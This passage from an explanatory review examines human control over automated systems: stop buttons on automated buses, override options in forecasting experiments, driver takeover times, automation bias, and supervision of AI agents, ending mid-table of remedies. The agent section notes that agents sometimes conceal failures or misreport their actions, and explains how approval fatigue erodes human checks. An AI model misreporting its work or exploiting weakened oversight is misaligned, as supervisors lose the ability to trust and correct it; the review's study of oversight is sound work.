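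Comfort is probably not the whole explanation, because the conflict is smaller than it looks. A passenger with a stop button still depends on the bus to detect a child stepping into the road, so the passenger remains vulnerable and still needs to trust the bus. The display gives the passenger no power over the bus, but it provides evidence of how the bus works, which is a good reason to trust it more. The stop button and the on-board operator fit Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, since passengers may have global trust in a bus with an operator but little strict trust in the bus alone.

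It also matters who holds the control. One participant disliked the stop button and did not want to ride if any passenger could press it, for instance on seeing a cat that the bus had already detected. Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema report an argument by Ferrin and colleagues that a person's own monitoring replaces their trust, while monitoring by others can either replace or support it. A professional operator seems to support bus passengers' trust, but a stop button that any nervous passenger can press may undermine it.

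The focus groups show how some people think about control before they have used it, but not how control affects trust. The participants were volunteers with ties to one hospital, discussing slow buses in a protected setting. Control was also far from their main theme; the researchers coded 7 passages about maintaining control and 25 about perceived safety. No one compared trust in buses with and without a stop button, though researchers have run experiments of that kind on other systems.

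### A simple model of delegating with control

Whether control makes people trust a system is separate from whether it makes the system worth using. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a user is deciding whether to hand a batch of invoices to an agent. Compared with not delegating, handing over the batch is worth

B − m − pL(1 − r)

where B is the benefit, m is the cost of monitoring, p is the chance of a failure, L is the loss if nobody prevents it, and r is the share of that loss that human control prevents. Let B be £10, p be 0.02 and L be £1,000, so that the expected loss without control is £20.

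| Control | m | r | Expected loss left | Value of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 0 | £20 | −£10 |
| Weak | £2 | 0.2 | £16 | −£8 |
| Break-even | £2 | 0.6 | £8 | £0 |
| Strong | £2 | 0.72 | £5.60 | £2.40 |

Without control, the user should keep the work. Strong control makes delegation worthwhile even though the agent is no more reliable than before, which is how control completes global trust. Weak control is worth having because it reduces the loss from £10 to £8 per batch, but it does not justify delegating, and it is dangerous if the user overestimates it. A user who believes that r is 0.72 when it is really 0.2 will delegate, expecting to gain £2.40 per batch, and will lose £8 on average instead.

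In the same model, control and trust become substitutes as the agent improves. Once p falls below 0.01, delegating is worthwhile even without control. Strong control still adds some benefit until p falls to about 0.003, after which the burden of monitoring outweighs its benefit.

Users may overestimate r for several reasons. In George and colleagues' simulator, feeling in control was a poor predictor of prompt reactions, and a driver who has never intervened has no experience to correct an overestimate. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that supervisors become less vigilant and anomalies start to look familiar, so r may fall over months while the user still assumes its original value. Closer monitoring might restore r, but it raises m, and monitoring everything an agent does defeats the purpose of delegating.

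The model treats p as fixed, although Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that control can make an agent more or less reliable. It also assumes that the user bears all losses. A driver who gets the benefit of automation while a cyclist bears part of L may find delegation worthwhile even when it isn't for the two of them together. Averages also don't show the risk of ruin, since a small firm might survive many £8 losses but not a single £1,000 one. Comfort could count as part of B, but then a disconnected stop button would raise the value of delegating for as long as passengers believed it worked.

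The calculation also leaves out needless interventions. A user may block a correct payment, just as a passenger may stop a bus for a cat it has already detected. If the user of the invoice agent did this on 5% of batches, and each time cost £60 in late fees and apologies, the average cost would be £3 per batch. Even with strong control, delegating would then lose 60p per batch instead of gaining £2.40.

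## Whether the option to override makes people use a system more

Removing the user's power to block payments would stop the needless interventions, but the user might also stop using the invoice agent. Designers often keep an override for this reason, hoping that more people will adopt a system they can correct. Whether this works depends on the measure. An override may affect how often people choose the system, how much they say they trust it, and how good their results are, and it can improve one of these while making another worse. Much of the evidence comes from forecasting tasks, where researchers can compare every answer with the truth.

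### Choosing a forecasting model

Many of these experiments were designed to reduce "algorithm aversion". Sunstein and Gaffe, in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe this as preferring human forecasters or decision-makers to algorithms that generally do better. They list several causes, including a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction against judgement by algorithms, and a belief that certain experts have knowledge an algorithm lacks. An override directly addresses the desire for agency and lets experts add knowledge they believe the algorithm lacks.

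Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more likely to use a statistical model when they could change some of its forecasts. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 American high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use the model, which the instructions described as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among participants who had to accept all the model's forecasts unchanged or do without it, 32% chose to use it. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

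A second study, with 816 people recruited online, varied how far participants could move the forecasts.

| Largest permitted change | Share choosing the model | Average change among those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Letting participants change the forecasts by any amount raised uptake by more than 20 percentage points, but the size of the permitted change made no detectable difference (p = 0.809). Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that participants wanted some control over the forecasts but did not particularly want more. Consistent with this, even participants limited to changes of 2 percentiles used only about two-thirds of that limit on average.

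The smallest adjustment was also worth almost nothing in money to most participants. They earned 50 cents if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and 10 cents less for each further 5 percentiles. At the model's usual error of 17.5, the bonus was 20 cents. Someone who moved every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would have cut the error to 15.5 and still earned 20 cents. The adjustment could still change the bonus for participants whose students happened to be easier or harder to predict.

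Participants may not have done this calculation. They may have imagined fixing an occasional glaring mistake, or disliked committing to 20 forecasts they had not seen. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also tested only limits between 2 and 10 percentiles, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a limit of 1 or 20 might have changed the result.

People are more willing to use forecasts they can adjust, whether the forecasts come from an algorithm or a person. In a supplementary experiment, letting participants change forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%. The share who chose another person's forecasts rose by a similar amount, from 21% to 41%. People seem reluctant to commit fully to any adviser they know to be imperfect.

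### Replications

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a preregistered study, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found much the same effect in a different task. Their 280 online participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. The model's average error was about 80 bikes. The share of participants who chose the model was 51.1% when they could not change its predictions and 73.9% when they could shift each one by up to 50 bikes (p = 0.003).

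About half the participants also saw charts of how the model used each piece of information. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't (p = 0.724), so there was no clear evidence that an explanation could make the override unnecessary. The charts may still have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. Participants saw them only in the introduction, and no one checked whether they had studied them.

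Another replication, by Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed the benefit of control over the outcome, such as changing a prediction. The study compared this with control over the process, such as deciding how to build the model. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. People with both kinds of control were no keener on the model than people with one. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, a shorter account of this work, also discusses how hard it is to replicate such experiments on crowdsourcing platforms.

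Letting people help set up a system may also reduce how often they override it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which forecasters who could select and tune their own model were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments later. People do not always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. A firm might reduce needless vetoes by letting its clerks help set up its invoice agent.

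Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' main studies chose between the model and their own judgement, so overconfidence could explain some of their reluctance to use the model. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, removed this factor by having 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another participant. The task was again to predict maths scores, and participants knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. They preferred the algorithm in 66% of choices when the recommendation was final, and this share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust the recommendation (p = 0.01).

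That is far below the increase of more than 40 points in Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, but the two figures measure different things. Sele and Chugunova's participants could adjust the recommendation whichever source they chose, so the option to adjust gave the algorithm no advantage. Most also preferred the algorithm from the start, which left less aversion to overcome.

### Giving up control for a better outcome

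The forecasting experiments offered an override at no charge. Outside the laboratory, people may have to choose between a system that leaves them the final say and another that performs better without them. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested this trade-off in three experiments with 211, 210 and 210 people. (The abstract gives a total of 841, but these samples add up to 631.)

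Participants compared an algorithm with a human expert. Each either left them the final say or acted automatically. Each also promised a high or low benefit, which was an expected return of 21% or 3% in the investment experiments and a match accuracy of 95% or 75% in the dating experiment. Participants then rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table gives average ratings according to what the algorithm offered.

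| Experiment | No final say | Final say | Low benefit | High benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 3.49 | 3.99 | 2.57 | 4.97 |
| Investment of a real £1 | No significant difference | No significant difference | 3.07 | 5.11 |
| Imagined dating service | 2.66 | 4.36 | 2.89 | 4.19 |

Having the final say mattered a little in the imagined investment and a great deal in dating, where it had a larger effect than accuracy. The results for the human expert followed the same pattern. When real money was at stake, participants chose the higher return and showed no significant preference for control. Schaap and colleagues interpret this as evidence that control is unimportant in a financial decision with real consequences.

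The small stakes weaken the real-money result. Participants in the imagined version pictured investing a tenth of their monthly income, while those in the real version had £1 from the researchers, and the promised returns differed by only 18p. Few people would feel much need to supervise an investment of that size, and the result might have been different with their own savings. How much control matters relative to benefits also depends on the benefits offered. A return of 21% instead of 3% is a very large reward for giving up a veto, and a rise from 9% to 10% might have persuaded fewer people.

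Even so, the experiments suggest that people don't always insist on control. Control seems to matter more when the decision is personal and success is hard to define. A person can reject a highly rated match for reasons that no accuracy score captures, whereas investors almost always prefer a larger profit.

### Satisfaction, confidence and trust

Uptake measures reliance, so it does not settle whether an override builds trust. Dietvorst and colleagues' third study comes closer to answering that question. It assigned 818 online participants a method for making ten forecasts. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could use them however they liked.

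Both groups with control were more satisfied with their method than the group without control (p < 0.001). They were not clearly more confident that the method had performed well (p = 0.196 with limited changes, p = 0.093 with free use). This resembles what the Berlin focus groups on automated buses found, where people seemed to like a stop button partly for the comfort it gave.

The participants then learned how accurate their forecasts had been and picked a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to change the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to (p < 0.001). This choice is a better sign of trust than a satisfaction rating, because these participants gave up the chance to intervene while money was at stake. By the end, the participants who had started with control also thought more highly of the model relative to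 themselves.

Unequal experience may explain some of the difference, however. In the first round, the group without control only looked at the model's forecasts, so they saw feedback on its errors but not on their own. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the group towards their own judgement in the second round. Some may also have wanted to make forecasts themselves after watching the model make ten.

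The evidence on vehicles is thinner. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti (2025) gave 36 people three virtual-reality rides in a car that drove itself under all conditions. One ride had no controls, one had buttons marked for informing and intervening, and one had both the buttons and explanations of what the car was doing. The main experiment compared spoken with written explanations. Trust was somewhat higher with spoken explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

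Avgousti reports that the buttons significantly increased trust among participants who viewed them positively. This comparison can't show that the buttons caused the higher trust, because it grouped people by their opinion of the buttons and not by whether they had them. A passenger who already trusts the car may like most things about it, including its buttons. The rankings are more informative, since every participant tried all three versions. Participants consistently ranked the two versions with buttons as less uncomfortable than the one without. That supports offering buttons to make passengers comfortable, but it is weaker evidence of whether passengers would be willing to depend on the car.

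Avgousti also repeats a common claim, citing earlier work, that optional controls build trust by making people feel less helpless. If so, a control could raise trust even if nobody used it. Dietvorst and colleagues' first two studies partly support this, because participants chose the model before making any forecasts, so the offer of control was enough to raise uptake. But participants presumably expected to use the control, and on average they did.

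None of these experiments isolates the effect of having an override without using it. To test this directly, researchers could give a random half of the passengers a working stop button and take everyone along the same uneventful route. If hardly anyone pressed the button and those who had it still reported more trust, its presence would be the likely cause. A second ride without the button would show whether passengers' trust in the car depended on being able to stop it.

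### Accuracy after people intervene

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first two studies, participants who could change the model's forecasts made smaller errors than those who could not. This was because more of them used the model, which forecast better than they did, and not because of the changes they made.

In the first round of the third study, nobody could refuse the model, which removed this advantage. Participants who altered its forecasts freely did worse than those who could not change them (p = 0.021), while those limited to changes of 10 percentiles did about as well as the unaltered model.

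Sele and Chugunova also found that predictions were less accurate when participants could adjust the system's recommendations. The average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 when recommendations were final (p = 0.04). Participants who could adjust the recommendations were nevertheless more confident in their predictions, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41 (p = 0.008). They received no feedback during the task that might have corrected this impression. The result shows that an override can raise both uptake and confidence while making decisions slightly worse.

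The participants changed 63% of the recommendations, but they were slightly less likely to change those with large errors. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors (p = 0.02). Their adjustments to the worst recommendations were also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the rest. An organisation could not have relied on these reviewers to catch serious mistakes.

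The likely reason is that participants had only the student profile, which the algorithm had already used. A student who scored far above or below expectations looked no different to them from any other. McDermid identified this problem when he said a supervisor needs knowledge from somewhere other than the system. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. For example, a shop manager who knows that a festival is coming may have a good reason to overrule a sales forecast based on past Saturdays.

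The recommendation can also influence the person reviewing it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, people who saw the model's forecasts and could use them freely made forecasts that differed from the model's by an average of 8.18 percentiles. The difference was 18.66 percentiles for people who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. This influence helped because the model was usually better, but it is a weakness when the system is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on judging criminal defendants in which incorrect support from a supposed AI system affected participants' judgements.

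People can sometimes improve on a model. Bohlen and colleagues found that 68 of their 280 participants beat the bicycle model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Average errors also fell as participants gained more freedom to change the predictions, from 128.3 bikes with no changes allowed to 109.5 with limited changes and 100.0 with unlimited changes. But the group allowed unlimited changes could not reject the model, so every member saw its predictions. Much of the improvement probably came from seeing them, especially since the difference between limited and unlimited changes was not statistically significant.

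### People subject to the decision

The participants in these experiments were users who could change a result themselves. A loan applicant cannot, because the bank's employee holds the override.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) asked 267 people to assess a fictional loan approval process. Descriptions of the process varied in whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human checked the algorithm for mistakes, and whether the applicant could contest the decision. Some participants read about a loan for a holiday and others about a loan for a home.

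Yurrita and colleagues found that the right to contest a decision made people rate the procedure as fairer, and that explanations raised their ratings of how fairly the bank informed the applicant. They found no evidence that human oversight improved either rating. Their exploratory analysis suggested that oversight might make the process seem less consistent and more biased. An applicant may reasonably wonder whether the employee will treat everyone alike, or whether checking the file will delay the loan.

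This contrasts with people's support for oversight in general. Sele and Chugunova asked participants whether a human should always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. The average answer was 75.3 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). People may support oversight in principle without finding a particular decision fairer because an unknown official has looked at it. The two groups of participants were also very different, so the contrast is only suggestive.

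Being able to contest a decision doesn't guarantee that people will approve of the process either. Yurrita and colleagues found that participants could still rate the applicant's voice and influence over the outcome poorly when an appeal was available. They also cite an earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs improved perceptions of fairness. However, Yurrita's participants were judging a description, and fairness ratings don't measure trust. Someone waiting for an actual mortgage might care more about how long an appeal takes and how often it succeeds.

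Allowing appeals may also preserve more of an algorithm's accuracy than having a person check every case. In the poster *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023) distinguish appeals from human oversight before a decision reaches the person affected, and argue that such prior oversight compromises the algorithm's benefits. An appeal brings in a human only when someone objects, and the person appealing may supply facts that the algorithm never had. But that person must first notice the mistake and have the time and confidence to challenge it.

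### Token control

An override is a token if people value it but it can hardly change the outcome. The 2-percentile adjustment was nearly a token, because it raised uptake from 47% to 68% even though perfect use of it would typically have left the bonus unchanged. Dietvorst and colleagues did not deceive the participants, who knew the limit and had to type out a sentence describing it. A company could easily be less open, for example by advertising that "a human makes the final decision" when its staff can move a credit score by only two points out of a hundred.

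This kind of control can make people trust a system more than they should. In the third study, participants who had been able to change the model's forecasts rated it more highly relative to themselves, although everyone had the same model. Their opinion moved in the right direction, because the model did outperform them, but nothing suggests that the effect depends on the model being good. If being able to make a small adjustment also made people think better of a poor model, they would overtrust it. Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that people might refuse an algorithm much less accurate than the one they studied, but they did not test this, and all their participants knew the model's average error, which buyers of commercial software often don't know.

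Supporters of limited overrides can reply that a few bad changes are a price worth paying if many more people use a better system. Suppose that an override raises the share of people using a model from a to b. Let g be the extra error people make without the model, and d the extra error that users add by overriding it. The override reduces the average error if

(b − a)g > bd

Dietvorst and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how large d can be before it cancels the benefit of the extra uptake. In the second study, allowing adjustments of up to 10 percentiles raised uptake from 47% to 71%. In the second round of the third study, average errors were 24.50 percentiles for people using their own forecasts and 18.20 for people using the unaltered model, so g is 6.3. On these figures, the override is worthwhile if d is below about 2.1. People who made limited changes had an average error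 of 17.90, slightly better than the model alone. Those who made unlimited changes averaged 20.25, so their d was 2.05, very close to the break-even point. The calculation is only approximate because it combines separate studies and participants chose their own methods in the second round.

The reply therefore has some force, but only if the system is better than the alternative and people are free to refuse it. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment the alternative was equally accurate by design, so g was zero and greater use of the algorithm could not make up for the bad overrides. If an employer can require everyone to use the model, the option to override does not increase uptake, and its value depends on whether people's changes improve the results. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that employees forced to follow an imperfect algorithm may become dissatisfied or push for a change.

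A tight limit can also do harm that doesn't show up in average error. A 2-percentile limit stops a forecaster from spoiling a good forecast, but it also prevents them from correcting one that is 40 percentiles off. It is like a brake pedal that can slow a car by only 2 km/h. Passengers might like it, and it would prevent needless stops, but it would be useless if the car failed to detect a pedestrian. A designer who limits everyday adjustments to protect accuracy still has to provide another way to stop the system when it is badly wrong.

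## Whether people can take control back in time

Brakes with full stopping power don't help a driver who presses the pedal too late. The person who has to step in has often been doing something else, since much of the appeal of automation is that it frees people for other tasks. In a takeover, a human resumes control from the automation. The person must notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do, act, and then get the system running steadily again. These steps can overlap, and a driver who has been watching the road may understand the problem before any alarm sounds.

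### The steps of a takeover

Drivers notice the need to take over most easily when the system warns them, but the warning may come too late. In real-vehicle tests, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that one car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. Drivers typically need several times as long to respond. Often the system gives no warning. Drivers initiate many takeovers in Level 2 cars without a request, so *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) times the driver's first action relative to the moment the system disengages.

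A person taking back control has to understand what the machine is doing, what is happening around it and what is likely to happen next. Human factors researchers call this understanding situation awareness. A driver who looks up from a film may see brake lights at once but not know about the motorcycle in the next lane. A clerk who reads that an invoice agent's payment has failed still has to find out whether the money left the bank.

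Drivers also need time to decide what to do. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, describe a 2013 experiment in which Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but with the shorter warning they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots.

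A driver who is holding something can be slow to take the wheel. The meta-analysis *Overall effects of non-driving related activities’ characteristics on takeover performance* found longer takeover times after activities that occupied the driver's hands or blocked their view of the road. Once the driver has the wheel, they must still stabilise the car, which may weave or brake too hard at first. Similarly, a clerk who stops the agent must then find out which suppliers it has already paid.

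### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people the hardest work while weakening the skills they need to do it. The operator's remaining tasks include those that designers could not specify in advance, such as dealing with an unfamiliar fault. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

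Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts a plant with few actions and its output moves smoothly to the new level, whereas a beginner overcorrects and the output swings above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own correction. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

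Operators also forget knowledge they don't use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Early automated plants could rely on operators who had once run them by hand, but later generations of operators would not have that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act within seconds can use only a fraction of that information.

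Watching the automation closely is not a realistic solution. Bainbridge cites experiments on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if engineers installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

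*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) describes the automation conundrum. The more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. One cause is complacency, or paying too little attention to a system, usually after it has run for a long time without trouble. Careful operators also lose track, because watching a machine do a task engages the mind less than doing it, and because automation can remove feedback they used to get.

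The conundrum doesn't make reliable automation more dangerous overall. If failures become ten times rarer and operators become twice as likely to miss each one, missed failures fall by 80%. But the operator is now a weaker safeguard, so a manufacturer who assumes that operators will catch the same share of failures as before will overestimate the system's safety.

Bainbridge drew on studies of process operators but did not estimate how quickly skills fade. Evidence from driving fits part of Bainbridge's argument. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the most important predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. But these results compare different people, so they don't show how one driver's skill changes over years of using automation.

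### Takeover times in cars

The usual average time for a driver to take over a car is 2.72 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected mean times from 129 studies. Those means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles. Takeovers seem to be faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers. Manufacturers' test drivers are usually watching for trouble, so this average is probably a poor guide to how quickly a driver watching a film would take over.

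Measured takeover times vary partly because researchers define the end of a takeover differently. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer to measure until the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10%. The time drivers take to get physically ready changes little between situations, perhaps because it is partly a reflex. Even a deliberate input only marks the start of manual driving, and it may be the wrong input.

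Average times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, the median time was 3.5 seconds, but the slowest driver took 6.7. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the 2019 meta-analysis used only mean times, although collisions come from the outliers. The participants in the studies it covered also knew they were in an experiment.

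Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations, when alerted by sound or vibration rather than only visually, and when they weren't using a handheld device or doing a visual task. They found no consistent effect of age. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were also faster, possibly because of practice or because they expected another. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* reports that drivers under no time pressure take longer than most published figures suggest, and that a side task makes their takeover times longer and more variable.

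In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane position and moderately more crashes. This doesn't prove that hurrying causes crashes, since an emergency can lead to both a fast takeover and a collision. Still, manufacturers should not present a short takeover time as evidence of safety.

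Findings conflict on how traffic affects takeover time. Sekadakis and Yannis associate each step up in traffic volume with takeover times about 11% shorter. But Körber and colleagues varied traffic within a single experiment and found that young drivers with no side task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Differences in equipment, alerts and participants can distort comparisons between studies, so the single experiment is probably the better guide to the effect of traffic, at least for drivers like those who took part.

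Research on takeovers gives designers few easy ways to improve them. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments. Side tasks made takeovers worse, particularly when the tasks made the same demands on the driver as driving. The kinds of extra information that researchers had tried giving drivers during the takeover had no effect. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, propose that the car predict whether a driver will respond, how quickly and how well, and warn a driver who is too absorbed in something else. They consider the accuracy of earlier prediction software, 61% to 79%, too low for practical use.

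### Twenty drivers in the Iowa simulator

Schwarz and colleagues measured several stages of a takeover in the same drivers. Twenty people each completed two 30-minute drives in a University of Iowa simulator, a full-size car cab inside a dome that moved to reproduce braking and cornering. While the car drove itself, they answered trivia questions on a tablet and were promised a $15 bonus for a high score. On one drive the automation handled a work zone, missing lane markings and a sharp curve by itself, while on the other it issued a takeover request ten seconds before each of them. On both drives it also issued requests for a slow vehicle ahead and for the motorway exit.

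| What the researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|
| Pressing the transfer button or brake after a request | 4.13 seconds on average |
| Taking over for the exit, after the first of three warnings | 22.37 seconds on average in the largest group |
| Looking at the road as much as normal | Often more than 20 seconds |
| Returning to normal steering | Up to 30 seconds |

The warnings before the exit came ten seconds apart. The largest group of drivers waited for the last one and took over about two seconds later, which suggests that the long delay had little to do with ability. Response times can therefore reflect how willing drivers are to take over, as well as how quickly they can.

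Schwarz and colleagues conclude that there could be a gap of 15 to 25 seconds in which the driver is in charge but may fail to respond to a danger. At 110 km/h, a car travels roughly 460 to 760 metres in that time. They also cite a 2014 study by Merat and colleagues in which drivers needed around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely. The drivers in Iowa generally became or stayed comfortable with the automation, and their comfort did not indicate that they might fail to respond.

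The measurements probably overstate the length of the gap. The researchers calculated the share of time that drivers spent looking at the road over a running window of 17 seconds, then estimated when it would reach 70%. If the window covered the preceding 17 seconds, a driver who watched the road continuously from the moment of takeover would still need nearly 12 seconds to reach 70%, because the window would include time spent on the trivia. Steering varied more in the first 30 seconds of manual driving than in the next 30, but some of that variation may have come from the curves and work zones that led to the takeovers.

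The drivers also faced no sudden hazard during the gap, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many would have missed one. Schwarz and colleagues did not try to measure situation awareness, which they consider hard even to define. A driver who presses the button within about four seconds may therefore not be ready to drive well.

### Checking a decision aid

People who review a computer's recommendations usually have more time than a driver and no vehicle to stabilise, but they struggle to notice when a recommendation is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a recommendation despite available information that contradicts it. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice.

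A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study both kinds of error in real decisions. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on administrative records, but the fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

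Workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers who investigated offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases from this range, compared with 15% of the others. When the correct score would have made an investigation the default, workers were about equally likely to order one whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

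Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. When the displayed score called for a mandatory investigation, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They ordered an investigation in 66% of these cases, and in 57% of those where the correct score would not have required it. For lower displayed scores, there was no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

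The workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard the call and could open the original records, which held correct information even when the tool had misread it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Sele and Chugunova's participants, who failed to spot the worst recommendations, had only the information that the algorithm had already used. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which advantage mattered, because they were analysing past decisions. The workers may have given more weight to an alarming call than to a number, without recognising any score as faulty. That would still protect children, but only if workers keep forming their own view of each case.

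*Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) gives a less reassuring picture. In the study, 63 people tried CoSLR, which uses several AI agents to help researchers find, analyse and summarise academic papers. The user must approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report, but can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation. After about 15 minutes with the tool, 22 participants (35%) reported high trust in its summaries and reports without additional human checking, while 19 reported low trust. People who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust its unchecked output more (a rank correlation of 0.30).

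These answers do not show that anyone skipped a check. Islam and colleagues measured an attitude with one question, and some participants may have taken "additional" to mean beyond the mandatory checkpoints. The researchers also did not assess the accuracy of the summaries, so it is unclear whether the trust was misplaced. The study does show that people can be willing to trust unchecked work even when a checkpoint is compulsory. A system's operators could not tell from a log of confirmations which users had read the report.

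### Supervising an AI agent

Someone using an AI agent may have to react quickly, as a driver does, as well as spot errors, as a reviewer does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents, as companies now build and use them, wear down the abilities of the people who supervise them.

They argue that users want the agent to finish a job but must also approve its steps, and that repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent's reasoning, plans and actions can also arrive faster than anyone can review them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for example, may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Agents sometimes conceal failures or misreport what they did, so their own accounts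 are not a safe substitute for checking.

Over time, the user gets less practice at the underlying work, much as Bainbridge's operators did. A person who learns a job with an agent may never develop the skill to judge its output. Mitchell and colleagues add a danger with no parallel in Bainbridge's plants, which arises because developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, making careful review even less likely.

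The evidence for this argument is uneven. Several studies have found that people take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. The evidence of lasting harm to people's abilities is weaker, and includes users' own reports and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do their work, and a supervisor who still does part of the work by hand might lose less skill. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and did not observe it.

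Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but it doesn't rule out improvement with practice. The second, more persuasive reason is that agents are changing quickly, so users may learn the weaknesses of one version just as another replaces it.

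### Remedies and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six categories. The examples here apply them to a clerk supervising an invoice agent.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The clerk records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent handles routine invoices within set limits and presents the rest in batches |
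| Behavioural monitoring | The firm plants false invoices to see whether the clerk catches them |
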